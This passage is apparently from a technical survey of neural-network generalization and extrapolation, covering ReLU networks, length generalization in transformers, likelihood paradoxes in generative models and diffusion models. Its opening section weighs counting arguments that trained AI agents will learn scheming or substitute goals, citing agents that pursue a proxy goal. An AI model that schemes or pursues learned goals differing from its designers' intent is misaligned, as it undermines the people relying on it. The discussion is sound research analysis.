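*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. It would predict failure in the experiments with seven binary inputs, because only about one in 200 billion of the functions that fit 64 of the 128 inputs gets more than 90% of the others right. The networks' bias nevertheless let them generalize well on simple targets.

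This refutes the strict version. Even some people who worry about scheming agree that treating all goals as equally likely is a poor model of training. There is also no natural way to count goals. In the seven-input network, counting parameter settings gives a very different result from counting functions, and goals described in words don't correspond to either parameter settings or functions.

The hazy version is harder to dismiss. *Counting arguments in ai safety* states the general form so that the conclusion holds only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. In the case of overfitting, the network's inductive bias was such a reason. Defenders of the argument say that it took people much trial and error to find methods that generalize, and that nobody has yet done the same to prevent scheming. This reply has some merit. Zhang and colleagues' networks generalized even without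 the usual measures against overfitting, but architectures and optimizers are themselves products of a long search for whatever did well on test data.

The comparison with overfitting is also weak because the argument about goals concerns situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour, and ordinary test data don't contain any. The CoinRun agents generalized very well to new levels with the coin at the end, but that success didn't help predict what they would do when the coin moved. CoinRun doesn't support the counting argument either. Nearly all the rules that fit the training levels would produce nonsense in the new ones, yet the agents learned a short, sensible rule close to what the designers wanted.

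How easy a goal is to learn seems a better guide to what an agent will learn than how many goals are possible. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that an agent achieves more often, as with the keys. But ease can't predict what an agent will learn if we call a goal easy only after the agent has learned it. Hermann and Lampinen avoided this problem by measuring ease in untrained networks, though only for simple cues in small classification tasks. No comparable measure exists for the goals of a large agent, and in CoinRun even two components trained together on the same levels did not learn the same goal.

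## What does a network predict far outside its training data?

Cue-conflict inputs still resemble the training data. Inputs further from that data may contain no familiar cue, but a network's outputs on them are often regular enough to predict. These outputs depend on the architecture, the loss, the form of the inputs and sometimes the random starting weights.

### Straight lines

A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, so with one input its graph has two straight pieces that meet at a bend. A network with one hidden layer adds up such units, so past the last bend its output is a straight line. For example, take

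f(x) = relu(x) + 2 · relu(x − 1) + 2 · relu(x − 2)

This function equals x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and stays within 0.25 of it in between. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 3, it is a good fit. But to the right of 2 it is 5x − 6, so at x = 10 it gives 44, where x² is 100. At −3 it gives 0, where x² is 9.

A network with more bends beyond 3 could follow x² further, but nothing in the training data requires them. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network, in the setting that the neural tangent kernel describes, approaches a straight line along any ray from the origin. At distance t, the slope differs from that line's slope by at most a constant divided by t. Bends are rare far out because of how training starts. If a unit's initial weight and bias come from the same bell curve, its bend has only about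 a 6% chance of lying at a distance of more than 10 from the origin, and in very wide networks training hardly changes either value. Experiments with other depths and widths gave the same pattern, with a straight line explaining more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

These networks therefore failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions well, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or some inputs were always negative. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection that lacks some combinations of features because camels appear only in deserts.

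Other architectures extrapolate differently. Networks whose units square their input can extrapolate quadratic functions if they have two layers but not if they have four, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. A designer can also build the nonlinear part of a task into the network. For example, an algorithm can find the shortest route on a road map by repeatedly adding the length of the next road to the distance so far and keeping the minimum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the learned part only has to add, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks built this way could handle larger maps and unfamiliar road lengths.

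### The best constant answer

For images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drifted towards a single constant answer as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

The best constant depends on the loss. Suppose three training examples have the targets 0, 0 and 10. Under squared error, a constant c has a total loss of

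c² + c² + (c − 10)²

which is lowest at the mean, 3.33. Under absolute error, the total for c between 0 and 10 is

c + c + (10 − c) = 10 + c

which is lowest at the median, 0. Under cross-entropy the targets are classes, and the best constant is their frequencies. With 70 cats and 30 dogs in training, it is 70% cat and 30% dog for every picture.

So two networks trained with different losses could fit the same three examples perfectly, yet one could answer near 3.33 and the other near 0 on a very unfamiliar input. Kang and colleagues did not train with absolute error, so the answer near 0 is only what their hypothesis implies.

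The experiments tested cross-entropy, squared error and a loss for networks that predict both a mean and a standard deviation. The eight datasets included photographs of objects, skin lesions and faces, as well as Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs ranged from blurred pictures to sketches of things that the network had seen only in photographs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. Their score was the average probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer on the test inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets look alike and 1 if they are easy to distinguish. As this score rose, predictions moved closer to the best constant, for all three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

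In the networks that predicted a standard deviation, it rose on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if outputs move towards the best constant. A simpler explanation, that outputs shrink towards zero, would also make a classifier's probabilities more equal, but it would not explain this rise. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less certain about those anyway.

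Kang and colleagues argue that a trained layer's weights respond strongly only to the few directions that the training inputs use. Unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so their features shrink from layer to layer until the biases, the constants that each layer adds, determine most of the output. In the last layer, w · h + b is roughly b when the features h are close to zero. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, the output was indeed close to the best constant.

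For squared error, there is a simple reason to expect this. Training stops changing the final bias b only when the errors average zero, and b then equals the mean target minus the average of w · h. If w · h averages zero over the training data, b is the mean target. Kang and colleagues' proof covers a simplified two-class classifier, in which the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary determine the bias. The bias therefore matches the best constant only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset.

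The straight lines usually rise or fall without limit, while other predictions settle on a constant answer, because the inputs become unfamiliar in different ways. If a ReLU network has no biases, making its input 1,000 times larger makes its output 1,000 times larger too, however weak the response was to begin with. Blurring a photograph leaves the pixel values in their usual range, so no increase in input size offsets the shrinking features.

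The drift also has exceptions. On adversarial pictures of digits, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the best constant. A network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurry, but gave higher and higher ages as Kang and colleagues added speckled noise. They suggest it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Classifiers that confidently label noise "guitar" don't fit the pattern either. Even where the drift occurs, the constant alone isn't enough to identify the loss, because 3.33 could be the mean of one set of targets or the median of another.

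Designers can make use of the drift by choosing a loss whose best constant is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which a correct label earns 1, a wrong label costs 4 and abstaining earns 0. They trained a network under squared error to predict the reward for each option, then picked the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of

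0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so the best constant favours abstaining. As pictures became noisier, the network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. The two earned similar rewards on familiar inputs, but the reward predictor did much better on unfamiliar ones. This caution depends on the payoffs. If a wrong label cost only 0.1, naming a class would earn 0.01 on average, and the same drift would lead the network to guess.

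### Extrapolating a sine wave

The form of the input can matter as much as the loss. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two networks with the same architecture to compute sin(x) for x between −π and π, then tested both between π and 3π. One network received x and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x).

| Input | Error inside the training interval | Error outside it |
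|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The pair repeats every 2π, so each test input looks exactly like one from the training interval and the second network doesn't have to extrapolate. It is an easy win, since one of its inputs is the answer. Still, nothing in the training loss distinguishes the two networks. The data also leave room for other continuations. The polynomial

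x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

stays within about 1% of the sine wave on the training interval, but at 3π it is about 796 and the sine is 0.

Pretrained models also depend on the form of the input. Giving TabPFN, a model for tables of data, the sine and cosine reduced its error from 226.2% to 0.1% without changing its weights. TimesFM, a forecasting model, continued the curve roughly as a sine wave even when the data came from the polynomial, so pretraining had evidently biased it towards repeating patterns.

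Aguilar and colleagues name three conditions for extrapolation, and argue that all of them are necessary:

- The inputs and outputs must be in a form that suits the process behind the data.
- The type of model must be able to express what remains to be learned in that form.
- The training data must cover the transformed inputs well enough to determine the answer.

Their test on planets shows why the type of model matters. They trained models to predict orbital periods from a planet's distance and its star's mass, using planets close to their stars, and tested them on more distant ones. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of these quantities. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, but a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, not much better than the 79.0% of a network given the original numbers. Coverage required roughly 4ᵈ examples in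 an artificial task with d periodic inputs, or about 65,000 for eight inputs. The claim that the three conditions are necessary rests largely on this task, where the right form was obvious.

Noise makes it harder still to choose between continuations. Suppose two curves differ by about ε inside the training interval, and there are n measurements with noise of size σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method using only these data can have a chance above

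Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

of picking the right curve whichever one is true, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. If ε is 0.01 and σ is 1, then 100 measurements give at most a 52% chance, and a 95% chance takes at least 108,000. The sine experiment had no noise, so this theorem doesn't explain its result. The data could in principle have ruled out the polynomial, but the network's bias still determined how it continued the curve.

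The wrong form can even score better than the right one inside the training interval. On the artificial periodic task, features with a frequency 10% too low gave a smaller error than the correct ones inside the training range, but an error about 30 times larger outside it. Checking candidates on points just beyond the sine wave's training interval identified the right form in all 300 trials, while cross-validation within the interval identified it in 81%.

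### Directions that training never reached

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) explains failed extrapolation through gradient features, the numbers in the list g(x) that defines the neural tangent kernel. It extends a 2020 theorem by Pedro Domingos, which adds up each training example's corrections over all of training, even as g changes. If the overlap g(x) · g(xᵢ) stays small throughout training, the example xᵢ has little effect on the output at x.

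Guo and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and drew a two-dimensional map of the gradient features. After training, these five digits formed separate clusters, but the digits 5 to 9, which the network had never seen, did not. Even the 7s, which look like 1s, formed no group of their own. This fits the theory but is modest evidence, because such maps distort distances and a network that has learned only to separate 0 to 4 has no particular reason to separate the other digits. In a better test, a network trained on all ten handwritten digits was tested on printed ones. It did fairly well on seven digits and poorly on 6, 7 and 9, and accuracy was generally higher where the gradient features overlapped more with those of the training images.

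In the paper's smallest example, a network with six ReLU units learns y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. If all the units' bends start at x = 1, training adjusts every unit and the test error falls steadily. If one bend starts at x = 2, that unit outputs zero on all the training inputs, so its gradient is zero and training never changes it. Beyond x = 2, the unit switches on and makes the prediction wrong by adding a slope left over from its random initialization.

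Domingos's theorem is also consistent with the drift towards a constant. The output changes one-for-one with the final bias for every input, so the bias's entry in g(x) is always 1. Corrections made to the bias therefore change the output even for an input that shares nothing else with the training examples.

### Longer inputs

Networks sometimes extrapolate exactly. A transformer shows length generalization when it learns a task on short inputs and then solves it on longer ones. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150, counting an answer as correct only if every step was right. The results depended heavily on the task.

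| Task | Works on longer inputs? | What a general solution has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string has more a's than b's | Yes | Compare two counts |
| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | Yes | Find the current symbol in the original and output the next one |
| Copy a string with repeated symbols | No | Tell identical symbols apart by position |
| Decide whether the number of 1s is odd | No | Track a value that every 1 reverses |
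| Add two numbers | No | Match up digits by position |

Huang and colleagues explain the pattern with C-RASP, a small programming language that can count symbols and compare the counts, but can use positions only in limited ways. They proved that if a C-RASP program solves a task, an idealized learner will generalize to longer inputs once its training inputs are long enough. This learner always chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits all the short inputs. Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates, and each wrong one fails on some training input once those inputs are long enough. Real training has no such guarantee, but transformers trained on 17 simple formal languages behaved as predicted, generalizing on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failing on the other four.

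A transformer that fails on inputs longer than those it trained on may succeed if it trains on longer ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite an experiment in which models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit addition and could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits could still be enough for 60. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first bounds on how long training inputs must be, for transformers with one or two layers and under extra assumptions. They argue that a short input can often stand in for a long one. For example, a layer that averages over symbols responds in the same way to 6 a's among 10 symbols as to 600,000 among a million. The short input has to be longer if the task requires more accuracy or the network's weights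 are larger.

Yang and colleagues then proved that no general formula for the length needed exists. For C-RASP programs with two levels of counting, and so for transformers with two or more layers, this length can grow faster than any computable function of the program's size. A computer that could calculate a sufficient length could decide whether two programs always agree by checking every input up to that length. This is impossible in general, because the programs can encode equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether every such equation has a solution. If the transformer rounds all its numbers to a fixed precision, as real hardware does, a length exponential in the program's size is enough, and sometimes necessary.

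Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer carry out any computation in principle, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, prove that with a fixed set of symbols, the guarantee of generalising to longer problems still covers only those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. Two obstacles are copying text with repetitions and finding the latest value of a variable that has changed several times. They address these by giving each item its own label and recording changes instead of values. The model can then find a variable's current value by counting. If the variable starts at 0 and the record shows one more change from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, its value is now 1. This format improved results on longer problems, both for transformers trained from scratch and for existing language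 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Even when a network could learn a general solution, training may not find it. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. All reached almost zero loss on the same data, but each learned one of two algorithms, depending on its random starting weights. Networks that sorted using only the first layer's attention (the part that looks up other positions in the input) failed on longer lists, while those that used the attention in both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

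Longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers. The simpler networks could not sort consecutive numbers even in short lists, but such lists are so rare among random ones that this weakness hardly affected the training loss. But the more complex solution isn't always better. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that relied on one layer's attention generalized better to longer lists.

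## Why do generative models sometimes score implausible inputs above realistic ones?

A generative model learns from examples and can produce new ones. Many such models also assign a likelihood to any input. Models trained on photographs often give their highest likelihoods to blank or nearly blank pictures, which they almost never generate. Using a low likelihood as a warning that an input is unlike the training data can therefore miss these pictures.

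### Training by maximum likelihood

Maximum-likelihood training looks for the parameters that make the training examples as probable as possible. It maximizes

log p(x₁; θ) + … + log p(xₙ; θ)

If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, the likelihood is q⁷(1 − q)³, where q is the chance of heads. This likelihood is highest at q = 0.7. The probabilities of all possible inputs must add up to 1, so a model can make some inputs more likely only by making others less likely. This is why people expected unfamiliar inputs to score low.

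Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested three types of generative model in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Glow is a normalizing flow, which turns an image into a list of numbers through reversible steps and scores the list under a bell curve. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it. A variational autoencoder generates images from a compact code. After training on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, all three gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

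The table gives Glow's scores in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of constant colour | 0.589 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 |
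| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value is about 3,300 bits per image. Glow therefore assigns a typical house number a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical test photograph. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained Glows did not remove it. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than house numbers.

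Part of the explanation is that some images need fewer bits under any reasonable model. For images from a given source,

average bits = entropy of the source + mismatch

The entropy is the average number of bits that a perfect model of the source would need, and the mismatch is the number of extra bits needed when the model is wrong. The Glow trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per value for them, so their entropy can't be much higher than that. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 therefore has a mismatch of at least about 0.33 bits per value, or 1,020 bits per image. It is a poor model of house numbers, but their entropy is so low that the sum of entropy and mismatch is still lower than for the photographs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an analysis of this kind by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. The low entropy doesn't explain why the mismatch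 isn't much larger, given that the model never trained on a house number.

### High density and typical samples

Even a perfect model can give its highest likelihood to something it would never generate. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 pixel values as independent and gives each a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) · ln(2π) − (x₁² + … + x₃₀₇₂²)/2

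The blank image at the mean has a sum of squares of 0. In an image drawn from the model, each of the 3,072 squared values averages 1, so their sum is usually within about 80 of 3,072. The blank image scores about 1,536 nats higher than a typical sample, yet the chance of drawing an image with half the usual sum of squares or less is below 10⁻¹²⁸. The density is highest at the mean, but so little of the space lies near it that almost all the probability is in a thin shell about 55 units from the mean.

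The same thing happens with plain probabilities. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but there are more than 10²⁹⁰ sequences with 600 heads.

The same is true of the scores in the table. At 0.589 bits per value, a constant image has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁹. Only 2²⁴ such images exist, because each of the three colours has 256 levels, so even if all of them scored that well, their combined probability would be about 2⁻¹⁷⁸⁵. A model can therefore give them these high scores while taking almost no probability away from the photographs.

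Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether an input is typical of the model. Their test compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of images with the average for the training data, and rejects the batch if its average is too far above or below that. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten such images. It rejected about 1% of batches of CIFAR-10 test images.

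A typicality test can't work when two kinds of image have the same likelihoods. A Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same range of likelihoods as the faces. Typicality also doesn't explain why a trained network's density is highest at simple images. Not every model has this problem. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models give these outliers lower likelihoods, though it finds that the densities of such models can be inaccurate away from the training data.

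### Complexity, variance and neighbouring pixels

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, scored many datasets with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Constant images received the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters and digits, and random noise received the lowest. The paradox is therefore limited to implausible inputs that are simple. They then simplified the noise by averaging it over larger and larger squares until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose as the squares grew. Across datasets, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was stronger than −0.9.

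They used this to correct the score:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the compressed size of the image, and both terms are in bits per dimension. The compressed size stands in for the entropy, so subtracting it leaves roughly the mismatch. The improvement was measured as the chance that a random house-number image is scored as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 test image. With Glow this rose from 0.083 to 0.950, where guessing would give 0.5. The correction helped much less when the two datasets were similar. For CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other objects, the figure for a PixelCNN++ model only rose from 0.526 to 0.535.

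Nalisnick and colleagues had suggested a different cause, which is that house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. For a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, they derived an approximate difference in average log-likelihood between SVHN and CIFAR-10:

(12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers are the differences in variance for red, green and blue, σ² is the variance of the bell curve, and the a's depend on the network's weights. Since the a's are squared, the formula can't give a negative result, whatever the weights are. Making pictures greyer lowers their variance, and this raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts.

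Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found a case that variance can't explain. They added faint noise to the house numbers, equivalent to changing each pixel by one or two brightness levels out of 255. This raised the images' pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet their likelihood fell below CIFAR-10's. The formula strictly applies only to the simplified Glow, but this is good evidence that variance doesn't explain the ordinary Glow's scores. Faint noise does make pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, which points to another cause.

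Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced it to how flows process images. Each layer leaves some of the pixels alone and uses them to compute a shift t and a scale s for the others:

new value = (old value + t) · exp(s)

The log-likelihood includes +s for every changed pixel, to account for the stretching, while the bell curve at the end penalizes large values. With only one layer, a pixel would contribute s − (new value)²/2, apart from a constant. A large s increases this contribution only if old value + t is close to zero, so −t has to predict the pixel well. If the typical prediction error is e, the best scale is 1/e and the contribution is ln(1/e) − 1/2. Halving the error therefore adds 0.69 nats per pixel value, or over 1,000 nats if it happens for half the values in a CIFAR-10 image.

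A flow can make such predictions without recognizing what is in the picture. One trained on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits very well, because a pixel surrounded by black is usually black in both kinds of image. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues added a bottleneck to the networks that compute s and t, so that the networks could no longer simply copy nearby pixels. The likelihood of clothing stayed about the same, but the likelihood of digits fell below it. In flows trained on faces, the same change narrowed the gap between faces and house numbers, though house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood.

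This is better evidence than a correlation with file size, because the researchers changed the suspected cause while keeping the loss and the data the same, and the scores changed. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders don't have these layers, so the mechanism can't be identical in every model. Still, a PixelCNN also assigns an image a higher likelihood when each pixel is easy to predict from those before it, and predictable pixels make an image easy to compress.

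### Can a perfect density define an anomaly?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better models wouldn't solve the problem, because a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so x = 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and x = 0.1 has a density of 0.2. If we instead describe the same data by z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, so all points score the same. With w = x⁴, the order is reversed, and the point x = 0.1 has a density of 50 while x = 0.9 has about 0.6. These changes lose no information, since x can be recovered from z or w.

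Changing coordinates divides the density at each point by how much the new coordinates stretch the space there. Le Lan and Dinh show that the right choice of coordinates can rank points by density in almost any order. They argue that whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on how it is described, which rules out defining anomalies by their density. The typicality test fails too, because in coordinates that make the density uniform, every point has exactly the average log-density.

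Le Lan and Dinh's argument covers only continuous inputs, whereas images are stored as whole numbers, whose probabilities don't change when someone relabels them. Pixels are also arguably not an arbitrary choice of coordinates. But plain probabilities don't identify anomalies either, as the coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows. The ratio of two densities for the same input doesn't depend on the coordinates, because stretching them changes both densities by the same factor. However, choosing the second density amounts to deciding what the anomalies are expected to look like. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating such assumptions openly.

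### What the scores reveal about the objective

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the training data puts no upper limit on the likelihood of other images. They start with any model that has a bounded density and draw a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together contain at most half the probability. They leave the density inside the balls unchanged and move all the remaining probability into tiny regions around any other images they choose. Shrinking these regions raises the density in them without limit, but doesn't change the likelihood of the training images.

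That model would give new photographs a density of zero, but a milder change also makes the point. A mixture could put 99% of its weight on the original model and 1% on a model that always produces one particular blank image. Every other image would lose about 0.01 nats of log-likelihood, compared with a typical total of over 7,000 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, so scores on training data and ordinary test data would barely change. The blank image would now have a probability of at least 1%.

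Which unfamiliar images get high scores depends mostly on the model's inductive bias, so a high score for a blank image doesn't show that training rewarded blank images. Normalizing flows can give unfamiliar images low scores. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a term to the loss that lowered the likelihood of a second dataset, the flow easily separated that dataset from the training data. But a flow trained this way to favour CIFAR-10 over faces still gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

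Lu and colleagues tested how much of the bias comes from the training images by retraining models on a single complex photograph. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the likelihood each model assigned them, and measured how well this ranking correlated with that of the same type of model trained on the full dataset. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on one complex image |
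|---|---|---|
| iGPT (a transformer that predicts pixels) | 0.03 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Glow | 0.48 | 0.84 to 0.89 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Glow had a moderate tendency to rank simple images higher even before training, so its architecture must contribute. iGPT had no such tendency at first but developed it after training on one complicated image, so simple images in its training data can't be the cause. PixelCNN++ seems to have learned the colours and textures of the one image it was trained on instead. Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why the tendency is so common.

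### Diffusion models on the same tests

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove it in small steps. Their likelihoods show the same pattern. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects its likelihood. Lu and colleagues found that a pretrained diffusion model's ranking of the CIFAR-10 test images had a correlation of 0.76 with a ranking by compressed size.

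*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) describes a sampler that steers a diffusion model towards images with high likelihood. Depending on how much noise was left when the steering began, the sampler produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, though the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples at each noise level had a higher likelihood than the steered one. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it further.

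They also report a 97% correlation between likelihood and the amount of information in an image, measured by file size. Six out of seven images in that test were deliberately blurred, so the correlation may be weaker among ordinary sharp photographs. The experiments still show that a diffusion model's ordinary samples are not its most likely images, just as ordinary samples from the bell curve in 3,072 dimensions are not its most likely points.

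Typicality can help here too. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains in detecting house numbers and constant images with a diffusion model and a typicality test on single images. The paradox also occurs with brain recordings. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a generative model gave higher likelihoods to artificially smoothed recordings than to normal ones, and completely flat channels also scored highly.

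### How diffusion models produce new images

Although inductive bias can make likelihoods misleading, diffusion models depend on it to generate anything new. During training, the network estimates an original training image from a noisy copy. The loss is the squared error, so the best estimate is the average of all possible originals, weighted by their probability given the noisy image.

Suppose the training set contains just two numbers, −1 and 1, and the noise has variance σ². For a noisy value y, the weights of 1 and −1 are proportional to exp(−(y − 1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(y + 1)²/2σ²), and the weighted average works out as

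best estimate = tanh(y/σ²)

For y = 0.2, the best estimate is about 0.2 when σ = 1 but 0.9999 when σ = 0.2. To generate a number, the model starts from a random value and repeatedly moves it towards the current estimate while lowering the noise level. As the noise falls, the estimate for a value even slightly closer to 1 than to −1 approaches 1, so the process ends at 1 or −1.

A diffusion model that reached the exact minimum of its training loss could only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models can generate new images because they don't reach that minimum, and those images usually make sense.

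Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested how much a diffusion model's output depends on the particular images it was trained on. They trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then had both generate images from the same initial noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks reproduced faces from their own sets. With 1,000, they generated faces that resembled training images with some distortions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either set.

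The networks had therefore learned almost the same function from different data. This is stronger evidence of generalization than equal errors on training and test images, because it compares the functions directly. It doesn't show that the function is correct, since two networks with the same bias could make the same mistakes.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for such mistakes by analysing how the networks remove noise. On photographs, the networks keep certain wave-like patterns that follow the contours of the picture and suppress the rest. The networks kept some of these patterns even on artificial images where this was not the best way to remove noise, which suggests that the patterns come from the networks' bias and not only from the data. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) gives further evidence of this bias in convolutional diffusion models, but transformers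 did not appear to share it.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the new images to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, meaning the output at a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The second is equivariance, meaning the network treats a patch the same way wherever it occurs. They derived the best possible estimate for a network with both restrictions. It is still a weighted average over the training data, but each pixel gets its own weights, which depend on how well the patch around it matches patches from anywhere in the training images.

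Locality lets different parts of a picture move towards different training images. If a picture had four regions that didn't affect each other, 1,000 training images would allow 10¹² combinations. In practice, neighbouring patches overlap and have to agree, so the result is a mosaic whose pieces fit together locally. Equivariance alone would only allow shifted copies of training images, so most of the novelty comes from locality.

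This theory uses a trained network only to set the patch size at each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory's images with those from small trained networks that started from the same noise. For the best architecture on each of four datasets, the theory explained a median of 94 to 96% of the variation in pixel values. It also explains why diffusion models sometimes draw people with the wrong number of limbs, since late in the process the patches are too small for one part of the picture to affect another.

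Locality explains less in networks with attention, which can combine information from distant parts of an image. On CIFAR-10 the theory explained a median of about 77% of the variation for such networks, and Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps turn the mosaics into coherent objects. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to models of images whose pixels take a fixed set of values. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels but only about 34 million possible patches of 5 by 5, so a training set can cover a far larger share of the patches than of the images. This may also be why networks trained on separate sets of faces learn nearly the same function, since two large sets contain much the same patches.

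### Ciphers and probable answers

Language models can be more accurate on a task when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" became "png". Although the rule is equally simple for every message, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one.

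McCoy and colleagues relate this to training on next-word prediction, which teaches a model which sentences are probable. Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to

(how well the answer fits the message) × (how probable the answer is as text)

Suppose the correct answer fits the coded message 20 times as well as a sentence with one word changed, but the changed sentence is 100 times as likely to appear in text. Combining the two makes the wrong sentence five times as probable as the correct one. If the model could decode the letters perfectly, the wrong sentence wouldn't fit at all, and how often it appears in text would make no difference. So the errors come from unreliable decoding combined with strong expectations about text. Next-word prediction rewards a model for relying on such expectations when it is uncertain,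 but it doesn't penalize exact decoding.

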